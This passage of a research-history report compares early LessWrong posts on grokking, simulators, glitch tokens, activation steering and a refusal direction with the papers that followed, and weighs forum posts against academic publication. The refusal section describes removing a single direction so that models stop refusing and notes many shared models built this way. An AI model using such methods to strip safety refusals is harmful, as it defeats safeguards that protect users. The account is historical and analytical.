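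| Modular addition | 15 August 2022 | 12 January 2023 | 150 days | ICLR, May 2023 | Liu and colleagues, in *Omnigrok*, 3 October 2022 |
| Simulators | September 2022 | May 2023, by Shanahan and colleagues | About 9 months | *Nature*, November 2023 | Scott Alexander's essay, January 2023 |
| Glitch tokens | 5 February 2023 | April 2024, by Li and colleagues | About 14 months | July 2024 | EleutherAI's post, 9 February 2023 |
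| Steering | 13 May 2023 | 20 August 2023 | 99 days | None known | Garrett Baker's post, 18 May 2023 |
| Refusal | 27 April 2024 | 17 June 2024 | 51 days | NeurIPS, December 2024 | Lee and colleagues, September 2024 |

These gaps are approximate. Nanda and colleagues published the grokking paper at ICLR, a conference that puts anonymous submissions online during review. The deadline was in September 2022, so a determined reader could probably have found the paper that autumn, before January. The gap for steering is arguably too short, because Turner's team had already used activation differences to change a network's behaviour in their posts about the maze-solving mouse. LessWrong's list of posts on the topic, *Activation Engineering*, dates the first of these to 11 March 2023. The team announced the maze paper seven months later, on 13 October.

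Posting may have caused part of the gap for glitch tokens, because authors have less reason to write a paper once people can cite their post. Rumbelow and Watkins found the tokens in mid-January 2023 and posted about three weeks later. They promised in their third post, *SolidGoldMagikarp III glitch token archaeology*, that a more serious research report would appear soon. MATS lists their original post as a research output, with 18 citations.

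### Why a head start is not the time the field gained

Suppose a team posts a result on day 0 and releases a preprint on day 100. If an unconnected group publishes the same result on day 30, the field would have had it by then anyway, so posting first gained the field 30 days. The team also gets credit for being first, but that doesn't benefit the field.

The date of the team's own paper might have been different too. Without a post to write and comments to answer, the team might have finished its paper by day 70. Or it might never have written one. Leech wrote the steering paper from the text of the post, so skipping the post would not necessarily have produced the paper any sooner. The gain is therefore

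time gained = (the earlier of *P* and *R*) − date of the post

where *P* is the date on which the authors' paper would have appeared if they had not posted, and *R* is the date on which someone else would have published an equivalent result. Nobody can observe *P*. Rival papers give some idea of *R*, but they are rarely exact equivalents, so the gain can differ from one part of a result to another. Even a long gain is worth little unless somebody used the time.

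### Steering: a rival within a month

Kenneth Li and colleagues had published a paper on a rival method, inference-time intervention, by 11 June 2023, when LessWrong carried a link to it. That was 29 days after the steering post and 70 days before the steering preprint. Turner and colleagues wrote that Li's group had developed a similar method independently. The timing supports this, since four weeks is very little time to read a post, design a method and write a paper.

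Li's group used statements labelled true or false to train a linear probe, a simple classifier, for each attention head. Each probe predicted from the head's activations whether a statement was true. The group picked the heads where the probes did best, computed a direction for truth in each, and added it to the head's activations every time the model predicted a token. Turner wrote on his website, TurnTrout, that this had doubled performance on TruthfulQA.

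Li's group needed dozens to hundreds of labelled examples for their method and used it only for truthfulness. Activation addition could work with two prompts and covered many topics and moods. So the post gained about four weeks for the general finding that researchers can compute a useful steering vector from differences in activations, and up to 99 days for the two-prompt version. But later researchers mostly abandoned the two-prompt version. Rimsky and colleagues averaged over many labelled pairs of answers, which in that respect is closer to Li's method.

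The post gained no time on the basic idea of adding a vector to a language model's activations, which Subramani, Suresh and Peters had already used in 2022. They kept a model's weights fixed and searched for vectors that would make it write a particular sentence. Turner and colleagues report that the text matched the target almost perfectly on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap between two texts. Subramani's group also used such vectors to change a text's style. But they had no way to get a vector with little computation, because each new one required its own run of gradient descent.

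### Modular addition: half the answer in May

*Towards Understanding Grokking*, by Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, appeared on 20 May 2022, 87 days before the grokking post. They trained a transformer to add modulo 53 and saw its embeddings form a circle when it began to answer unseen sums perfectly.

To explain why an orderly arrangement helps, they studied a simpler network that adds the embeddings of two numbers and passes the total to a decoder. Suppose the embeddings of 6 and 8 add up to the same vector as those of 5 and 9. If the network has learned that 6 + 8 is 14, it must also answer 14 for 5 + 9, because the decoder receives the same vector both times. With enough training examples, such constraints leave only one possible arrangement, apart from its position and scale. For ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9, the theory predicted that about 40% of the sums would be enough, and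 experimental results matched this prediction.

This explains the circle but not what the transformer does with it. Liu and colleagues didn't identify the separate frequencies, the trigonometric identities or how the network scores its answers. They also revised the paper after the grokking post came out, and the revision cites the post, so some details could be newer than May. The two groups were certainly aware of each other. In the comments under the post, Nanda pointed to a video by Eric Michaud, one of Liu's co-authors, which showed that the embeddings already look fairly circular at the start of training when viewed along the axes of the finished circle.

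There is little sign that Liu's group would have found the rest by January. By October, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark had turned to the size of the weights, the subject of *Omnigrok*.

A more complete rival appeared on 6 January 2023, 144 days after the post and only six days before the preprint. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights that solve modular addition, without training a network at all. The network has one hidden layer and no attention. To add *n* and *m* modulo *p*, hidden neuron *k* first computes

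cos(2π*kn*/*p* + φ₁) + cos(2π*km*/*p* + φ₂)

where φ₁ and φ₂ are random shifts that differ from neuron to neuron. The neuron then squares this sum. Squaring produces a product of the two cosines, which Nanda and Lieberum's transformer could only approximate, and that product contains a wave in *n* + *m*. The output weight for each candidate answer *q* is another cosine, with a shift φ₃. Multiplying by it gives several terms, including

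½ cos(2π*k*(*n* + *m* − *q*)/*p* + φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃)

Gromov chose φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂, so the shifts cancel and this term reaches its maximum of ½ in every neuron when *q* is the right answer. The other terms keep random shifts and mostly cancel when the network adds up its neurons. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, the matching terms add up to 500, while each set of leftover terms typically adds up to between 6 and 22. Networks that Gromov trained in the ordinary way reached nearly the same solution, with shifts that approximately followed the same rule.

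*Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) treats these weights as an implementation of the Fourier algorithm that Nanda and colleagues described. Gromov's network had no attention, unlike the transformer, and used all the frequencies instead of a few. His paper did not use progress measures to track how the circuit formed, but it gave exact formulas, covered other functions such as *n*² + *m*², and showed grokking without weight decay or any other explicit regularisation.

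Gromov's paper cited the grokking post, so it can't show what would have happened without the post. If Gromov would have written the same paper anyway, the post's lead on the central idea was 144 days, not 150. If the post helped, Gromov was using the head start it gave. A gain of four or five months is plausible here, which is more than the dates support for steering.

### Simulators, glitch tokens and refusal

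The paper closest to janus's "Simulators" was Jacob Andreas's *Language Models as Agent Models*, which appeared in December 2022, about three months after the post. Andreas argued that a language model can infer traits of a text's likely writer, such as beliefs and goals, without observing them directly, and use them to continue the text. An ideal predictor would similarly infer from a person's first answer that the person is careless. Andreas also reviewed experiments that supported his argument, whereas janus had none.

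Andreas wrote about the person behind a text, not everything a text can portray, and he did not contrast the model itself with the agents, oracles and genies of earlier AI theory. The post was about three months ahead in observing that a model can represent many different writers without being any of them, and its vocabulary had no obvious competitor. But by janus's own account, most of the ideas were already two years old, so the delay before posting lost far more time than posting saved.

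A few people had already discussed glitch tokens publicly when Rumbelow and Watkins posted. By 2 February 2023, three days before the post, people in a Twitter thread had singled out " SolidGoldMagikarp" and invited readers to try making GPT-3 repeat it. One of them reported matching instruction-following models to their base models by comparing how each model failed. EleutherAI's post of 9 February describes the same technique, so that work shouldn't be credited to the SolidGoldMagikarp post.

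The thread had no systematic search, no list of more than a hundred strings and no explanation based on the tokenizer's data. Somebody might have added these soon afterwards, since the work needed little more than a few weeks and access to the models, so the 14 months before the first paper are a poor estimate of how much time the post gained. The post turned a curiosity into a research subject, but nobody knows how long that would have taken without it.

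Posting the refusal result first gained at most 51 days. Parts of the result were already public in *Representation Engineering* and in an August 2023 LessWrong post by Nina Rimsky (now Nina Panickssery) on red-teaming models through their activations. Neither showed that removing one direction stops many models from refusing, with little damage to their other abilities. It isn't clear whether another group was close to showing this by June 2024. Even if no one was, 51 days is a short time in research, and Arditi and colleagues were still revising the preprint in October.

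### Who used the time

The best evidence that a head start mattered is work that other people began during it. For steering, dated LessWrong posts record such work. Baker tried activation additions on a small network for recognising handwritten digits and posted the results on 18 May, less than five days after the steering post. Another experiment, on a small residual network, followed on 22 May. On 24 July, Turner's team published a list of open problems, including a reader's suggestion to find out how an overly large coefficient breaks the model. Turner, posting as TurnTrout, invited interested readers to a Slack server to coordinate projects.

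Rimsky posted about using steering to reduce sycophancy on 28 July and again on 9 August. These posts began the work that led to the Llama 2 paper, which was public by the following January. On 17 August, three days before the steering preprint, a user called ojorgensen analysed why activation additions work better with a subtraction. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023) followed as a preprint on 6 December. The username and the shared subject suggest that the paper grew out of the forum post.

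If these people had learned of the method only from the preprint and responded just as quickly, Rimsky's first sycophancy post would have appeared in early November and Jorgensen's in late November. The delay would probably have been shorter, because the paper by Li's group would have given them another place to start. Still, people did use the 99 days before the preprint to work on the method, and at least one of their projects became influential.

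The evidence is weaker for the grokking post. Liu and colleagues cited it in *Omnigrok* 49 days after it appeared, but for a side observation that the weights grow while the network memorises, then shrink below their starting size when it generalises. The citation shows that other researchers were reading the post but doesn't show that it started their project.

The paper by Chughtai and colleagues on groups came out in February 2023, too soon after the January preprint to have started from it. But it is weak evidence that the public post saved time, because Nanda and Lawrence Chan worked on both this paper and the grokking paper, so they already knew the result. The post may have helped them find collaborators, since Nanda and Lieberum asked readers who wanted to work on the open problems to get in touch, and Nanda was looking for an intern or research assistant.

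Commenters on the refusal post mentioned some early uses of the technique, but these were applications rather than studies of it. The publication dates of later papers can't show whether work on any of them began during the seven weeks.

### What five successes cannot show

This report covers these five posts because they are famous, so we can't tell from their histories how often posting early succeeds. If ten technical posts of this kind had appeared in these years and five had started lines of research, posting early would look very worthwhile. If 500 had appeared and the same five had succeeded, most early posts would have had little effect, and some would have wasted readers' time with incorrect results.

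The sample is extreme even when judged by forum scores. Of the 57 posts LessWrong lists under activation engineering, the steering post has the highest score, 439 points, and more than half have fewer than 40. Rumbelow and Watkins's post now has 677 points, while others published the same day include ones with scores of 61, 9 and −14. High scores don't identify every productive post, though. Jorgensen's has only 21 points but probably led to a paper.

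Nobody appears to have published a count of comparable posts that led nowhere or proved wrong. LessWrong's annual review comes closest, but it covers only posts that users nominate, so it leaves out most failures. MATS's list of research outputs would be useful because it includes both posts and papers, though it would still miss projects that produced neither.

In a proper study, researchers would draw a random sample of the posts from, say, 2022 and 2023 that reported a new technical result about AI models, without looking at scores or citations. They would leave out posts that only announce a finished paper, as at least seven of the 57 posts on activation engineering do. They would then follow each result for three years and record whether anyone repeated it, refuted it or built on it, and when the closest independent result appeared. Reviewers who did not know a post's score would judge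 whether its main claim had held up.

This would measure how often posts succeed, but not how much posting contributed, because authors may choose to post their most exciting results. To estimate that contribution, the researchers would need to compare the posts with preprints on similar subjects whose authors had not posted first. They would also need to ask authors whether they had planned a paper before posting, preferably early enough that the outcome didn't affect their answers.

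An experiment would be more convincing. A mentoring programme such as MATS could ask teams with a new result to either post it at once or wait for the preprint, with the choice made at random. The experimenters would count the days from the result, not its publication, until someone outside the team built on it. Teams racing another group, or with a finding that affects security, would have reason to refuse. News of the delayed results would also leak through talks and conversations, making posting look less useful than it is. Because research projects vary so much in length, a trial with a few dozen teams could probably detect only a very large effect.

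## How the work reached people beyond the forum

Neel Nanda has given the most detailed account of how any of the five results spread. In the comments on the grokking post he wrote with Lieberum, he reviewed both the post and the paper that grew out of it. He wrote that the work went viral on Twitter, with about 300,000 views and 1,000 likes. The paper gained more than 100 citations in under a year. ICLR made it a spotlight paper, and by Nanda's count it was the joint first paper on mechanistic interpretability at a top machine learning conference.

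He guessed that submitting to ICLR had produced some of the benefit to the field, but probably less than half. The benefit he had in mind was mostly the people and attention that the work drew to mechanistic interpretability. He thought going viral had done much more to make people aware of the work, while the conference had made it look more respectable and made it easier to cite. Peer review had improved the paper, but he found the process tedious and was grateful that Lawrence Chan had done almost all of the work.

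A Twitter view means only that a message appeared on someone's screen, and there was only one like for every 300 views. Nanda discounted a good part of the citations, because many papers cite the work only to show that mechanistic interpretability exists as a field. He cared more about how many papers would not exist without it, and named four that built on it substantially, including Chughtai's, which he had supervised. His estimate compares the conference with everything else combined, so it doesn't show how much the forum post contributed, since a Twitter message can link to a preprint as easily as to a forum post.

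Nanda had tried to turn the post into a preprint. He first submitted a PDF of the web page, which arXiv rejected as a blog post. He then paid someone about $200 to convert it to LaTeX, the typesetting system that most papers in the field use. ArXiv rejected this version too, without giving a reason, and he gave up for the time being. One commenter had heard that an arXiv moderator liked the content and blamed the formatting, but the second rejection suggests that formatting wasn't the only obstacle. The preprint of January 2023 was a rewritten paper with new experiments. If arXiv had accepted either earlier version, the post's head start would have been much shorter than 150 days.

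### What is known about the other four

Nanda also reviewed the refusal work, which he had supervised, in a later comment under the post by Arditi and colleagues. The paper had more than 400 citations, the most of any he had supervised in MATS. For a while, people often named it when he asked what had drawn them to mechanistic interpretability, and it inspired at least some research inside every frontier laboratory. Its influence surprised him because the team had fallen back on looking for a single direction after its search for a circuit stalled, and he had thought it was already widely accepted that models represent most concepts this way.

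Nanda now thinks a compelling application caught people's interest because it showed interpretability doing something that is hard to fake. As a result of the paper's fame, he often meets people who wrongly believe it introduced steering vectors, so its team has received some of the credit for earlier work, though it never claimed any.

Outside research, the technique spread mainly as software. About 5,000 models on Hugging Face, a site where people share models, are named after an adapted version of it, and three of them have more than 100,000 downloads. Many people who downloaded these models had probably read neither the post nor the paper. Nanda had expected little demand, since anyone who wanted a model without refusals could already fine-tune one. He has since concluded he was wrong, and he gives some of the credit to people who wrote good libraries and tutorials. He still believes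 such models would have been available anyway.

The only comparable account for "Simulators" is janus's remark that the paper in *Nature* restated the post. If so, publication in the journal brought readers and a respectable citation but few new ideas. Turner's team and the finders of the glitch tokens don't seem to have published similar estimates. The best evidence on how these results spread therefore comes from one person, writing about two results that both became papers at leading conferences.

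The glitch token work comes closest to showing how often a post is cited when its authors don't also write a paper. Rumbelow and Watkins's original post has 18 citations, a small fraction of the refusal paper's total. But its subject is narrower, and since 2024 researchers have been able to cite Land and Bartolo's paper instead, so the low figure partly reflects the habit of citing papers rather than a lack of interest.

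### Notebooks and lists of open problems

Three of the teams published code that readers could run immediately in notebooks on Colab, a Google service that runs programs in a web browser. The grokking post on the forum was a link to such a notebook, so readers could find the argument and the code in one place. Turner's team offered a notebook that built their method from scratch, for people who learn better through code. Arditi's team linked to a simple demonstration.

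Readers used the notebooks. One called the steering notebook very educational. Another got the method running on LLaMA-7B, then discovered that the team already had a better version for that purpose. A third built activation additions into a tool for studying small agents that move around a grid, and used it to scan a range of coefficients. Anyone could try the glitch tokens without a notebook by typing one into ChatGPT.

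Researchers also release code with papers, but the code shared through forum posts came out early, and readers could report problems with it on the same page.

The lists of open problems had less visible influence. Nanda and Lieberum's question about how language models add was partly answered only in 2025, and by then researchers hardly needed a list to think of it. The steering team's list came with an invitation to a shared chat server, which may have mattered more than the questions. But researchers rarely record in their papers where they got an idea, so such lists could have had more influence than anyone can now trace.

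### Mentoring programmes

The glitch token and refusal projects both took place in MATS, and *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* lists a MATS affiliation. In these cases the programme helped produce the result before anyone posted it.

Mentoring also turned readers into researchers. At least one of Nanda's MATS scholars said the grokking work had brought him into the field. A reader like him can apply to a programme, work for some months with someone who knows the subject, and then post a result that attracts the next applicant. The forum makes the work visible to newcomers, but they also need supervision, colleagues and often money, which a post can't provide. Without the forum, MATS could still have trained Arditi and his colleagues, and they would presumably still have written their paper.

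### Names that later papers adopted

Turner's team coined "activation engineering" in their post, but named the first version of their paper *Activation Addition*, after the specific method. Gavin Leech's page on the paper, *Steering Language Models Without Optimisation* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), shows that the ICLR version put the broader term in the title and listed unifying past work under that term as a contribution. Hao and colleagues then used the term in the title of their 2025 paper on contrastive methods.

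The name has not become standard, though. Wehner and colleagues, whose survey drew on more than 130 papers, preferred Zou and colleagues' term "representation engineering" because researchers can also control a model's representations by changing its weights. They mention "activation engineering" as an alternative. Their search terms included "activation steering" and "representation engineering" but not Turner's phrase.

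The term "glitch token" caught on more slowly. Early posts on LessWrong's page for the subject have "anomalous tokens" in their titles, while later ones, including several by Watkins and other users, have "glitch tokens". Some research papers use that name, and others use Land and Bartolo's "under-trained tokens". Land and Bartolo's term is more exact and better suited to measuring a fault in training, but people who only want to describe a model's odd behaviour have had little reason to adopt it.

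A later author's use of the same name is decent evidence that they had come across the idea, but it doesn't show whether they found it in the post, the paper or somebody else's summary.

### What academic surveys leave out

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed AI safety research by searching Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of mainly peer-reviewed work. Their search, completed on 1 November 2023, found 2,666 papers. They added 117 more by following citations from eleven influential papers, and kept 383 after screening. They did not cover LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, which they described as central platforms for some communities, and they acknowledged this as a limitation. They also left out most preprints. When they searched, the glitch token work existed only as posts and the steering work only as posts and a preprint, so the search could not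 have found either in its original form.

The survey by Wehner and colleagues shows how much a paper can help work reach people beyond the forum. They started from three papers they considered seminal, including the steering paper, and looked for later work that cited them. A forum post without a paper would have been a much less likely starting point. They also dated each result by when it first appeared as a paper or preprint, so their timeline places Turner's method in August 2023, three months after it appeared on the forum.

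Their figures suggest that the subject had spread well beyond the forum by September 2024. Of 87 papers published before then, 58 had only academic authors, 19 had authors from both universities and companies, and 8 came from companies alone. But many of these academics built on the papers from Li's and Zou's groups, so the figures don't measure the influence of Turner's post.

Readers outside universities can also miss forum work that isn't listed in academic indexes. One LessWrong user who had written evidence summaries for governments and companies reported that such summaries almost always excluded anything not listed in Google Scholar or a similar index.

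### The argument for papers

In August 2022, the month of the grokking post, Jan Brauner urged forum authors to put their more paper-like posts on arXiv. Brauner argued that academic search engines would then list them, newsletters would carry them, and visible citations would attract more readers and citations. A paper would also make it harder for someone else to extend the idea slightly and claim credit for all of it. Brauner recommended arXiv only for posts that would fit in among papers, and thought most would not. In *Why you should publish your research in academic fashion*, Waschke-Wischedag (2023) argued more bluntly that people who publish only on a few chosen websites prevent most researchers from ever noticing their work.

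David Krueger, an academic who later co-wrote the survey by Wehner and colleagues, said alignment researchers had told him they saw no need for papers because they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. He answered that they were ignoring strangers who might have useful expertise. He suggested that funders should pay only for work that outsiders could read and assess. He also suspected that staying out of journals protects researchers from more skilled competitors, though he called this suspicion cynical.

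This last suspicion is the weakest part of Krueger's argument. One commenter pointed out that anyone can follow a link to a public forum. Another thought it more likely that people overestimate the effort papers take because writing them is boring. Krueger replied that he was describing the effect of the habit, whatever people's motives.

Other readers gave his main point better support. One had shown forum posts to people in machine learning, who often couldn't judge them because the posts weren't tied closely enough to mathematics or code. Another, who had moved from a university to mainstream machine learning research, often found posts harder to understand than papers. David Manheim, who writes for both kinds of outlet, thought forum authors can easily repeat earlier work they don't know about and mistake it for progress. The long arguments over credit under the steering and refusal posts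 show that this is a real risk, although in those cases critics found the earlier work without a referee.

### The argument for posts

Steven Byrnes, who works on alignment and neuroscience, gave the fullest reply. He thought that aiming to publish at a machine learning conference could cut some people's useful work by half or more, partly because it affects which projects they choose. He also doubted that it would bring many readers. When he contacted scientists about their peer-reviewed papers, some told him he might be the first person other than their collaborators and referees to have read one closely. He argued that a post written without forum jargon can reach the same specialists and takes far less time.

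Byrnes reached neuroscientists by writing posts for them and emailing the ones whose work he discussed. Manheim replied that few people put that much energy into it, and that an early-career researcher without a doctorate may need a conventional record before strangers take an email seriously. He also argued that authors do the work of writing a paper while others get most of the benefit, so authors who consider only themselves will write too few.

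One newcomer from neuroscience went further than Byrnes and said other sciences should copy the forum. This commenter called waiting for referees an "insane slowdown" and said public comments produced more analysis in less time. That may be true of a post with good comments, but many posts get few of them.

The two camps partly agree about preprints. Byrnes objected mainly to conference review and thought a preprint could be a great choice in some cases, while Manheim recommended that authors begin with preprints. Someone in a similar discussion on the EA Forum, a related site, pointed out that an author can do both by writing a paper and then linking to it from the forum. Four of the five subjects here had both a post and a preprint within about nine months. The remaining question is how much work the second version takes.

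### What it costs to turn a post into a paper

Several people have reported figures for turning a post into a paper, but these vary greatly because the work can be anything from changing the layout to running new experiments.

| Work | Effort on the original | Extra effort for the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda and Lieberum's post on grokking | Not reported | About $200 for LaTeX, then a second rejection |
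| Manheim and a co-author on Goodhart's law | Well under 300 hours | About 100 hours |
| Issa Rice and Manheim on agent foundations | Probably under 20 hours of writing | 109 to 149 hours |
| A project on modelling AI risk | 1,000 to 3,000 hours | A few dozen hours of editing, for about $2,000 |
| The steering post | Not reported | 190 hours by Leech, over all versions |

Goodhart's law says that a measure becomes less reliable when people make it their target. Rice logged 89 hours on the paper about agent foundations, the study of the basic mathematics of goal-directed systems, and Manheim estimated that he had added another 20 to 60. Converting the post into a paper therefore took at least five times as long as writing the post. The risk project took less work to convert because its text was already close to a finished report.

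Some of this time went into the substance of the work. Manheim thought that the extra explanation, figures and citations had improved it, but that the scholarly style and the struggle with page margins had not. *ActAdd Steering Language Models Without Optimization*, the forum post announcing the steering paper, described the paper as the earlier work plus "a few systematic tests". Leech spent much of his 190 hours on those tests and on the later ones that led the team to withdraw their boldest claim.

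Authors also risk spending time on a submission that arXiv rejects. Dan Hendrycks supported putting the best forum work on arXiv, but as a rule of thumb he advised against submitting anything that had taken less than 300 hours, because moderators dislike half-finished ideas. Manheim's paper on Goodhart's law shows that this rule is too strict. The original post took much less than 300 hours, yet the paper gained seven citations in its first year and about 50 more after that. Byrnes paid someone to convert a long series of his to PDF, but arXiv rejected it and he put it on another repository. Another user got a Word document accepted by making it look like a standard paper. One of LessWrong's developers nearly finished a tool for exporting posts as academic-looking PDFs but shelved it, though Nanda's experience suggests that such a tool would not have been enough.

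### Papers and laboratory blogs in 2026

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026), a pilot study published in July 2026, examined ten alignment papers, including four on learning from human feedback and two on mechanistic interpretability. Nine discussed their limitations in some depth, but none cited an independent replication of its central claim, an outside audit, or a test in which outsiders tried to make the system fail. One argument for papers over forum posts is that they meet a higher standard of evidence, but these results give some reason to doubt that the standard includes independent checking.

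With only ten papers, the true share could be as high as 28%, in which case a random sample of ten would contain no such paper about 4% of the time. Navaie also scored the papers alone, though a larger study with a second scorer is under way. A bigger problem is that other people usually attempt a replication only after a paper comes out, so the paper can rarely cite one. The grokking paper would score badly by this measure, even though several groups later re-examined its algorithm and found where it does and doesn't hold. The study shows that outside checks seldom come before publication, but it did not include forum posts, so it can't show whether they do better.

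The largest laboratories now publish informally as well. Anthropic started a blog for alignment research that was not ready to be a paper or did not need to be one, and OpenAI followed with its own. When a LessWrong user suggested that Google DeepMind do the same, one of its researchers answered that the company's safety teams already post such work to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, including regular updates from the interpretability team. The researcher thought a separate site would mainly attach the company's brand to the work, which could attract more readers whether or not the research was good. The user withdrew the suggestion.

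DeepMind keeps a blog for more finished work. For one paper, it prepared two different posts, one on the blog for machine learning researchers with some interest in safety and one on LessWrong for people who worked on the subject full time. An OpenAI employee agreed to copy that company's blog posts to the forum after a reader said they would be easier to find there. Independent researchers have no company blog, and the first-time authors among them now face arXiv's stricter endorsement rule. Much like Nanda in August 2022, many of them can post a result immediately but have no quick way to get it onto arXiv.
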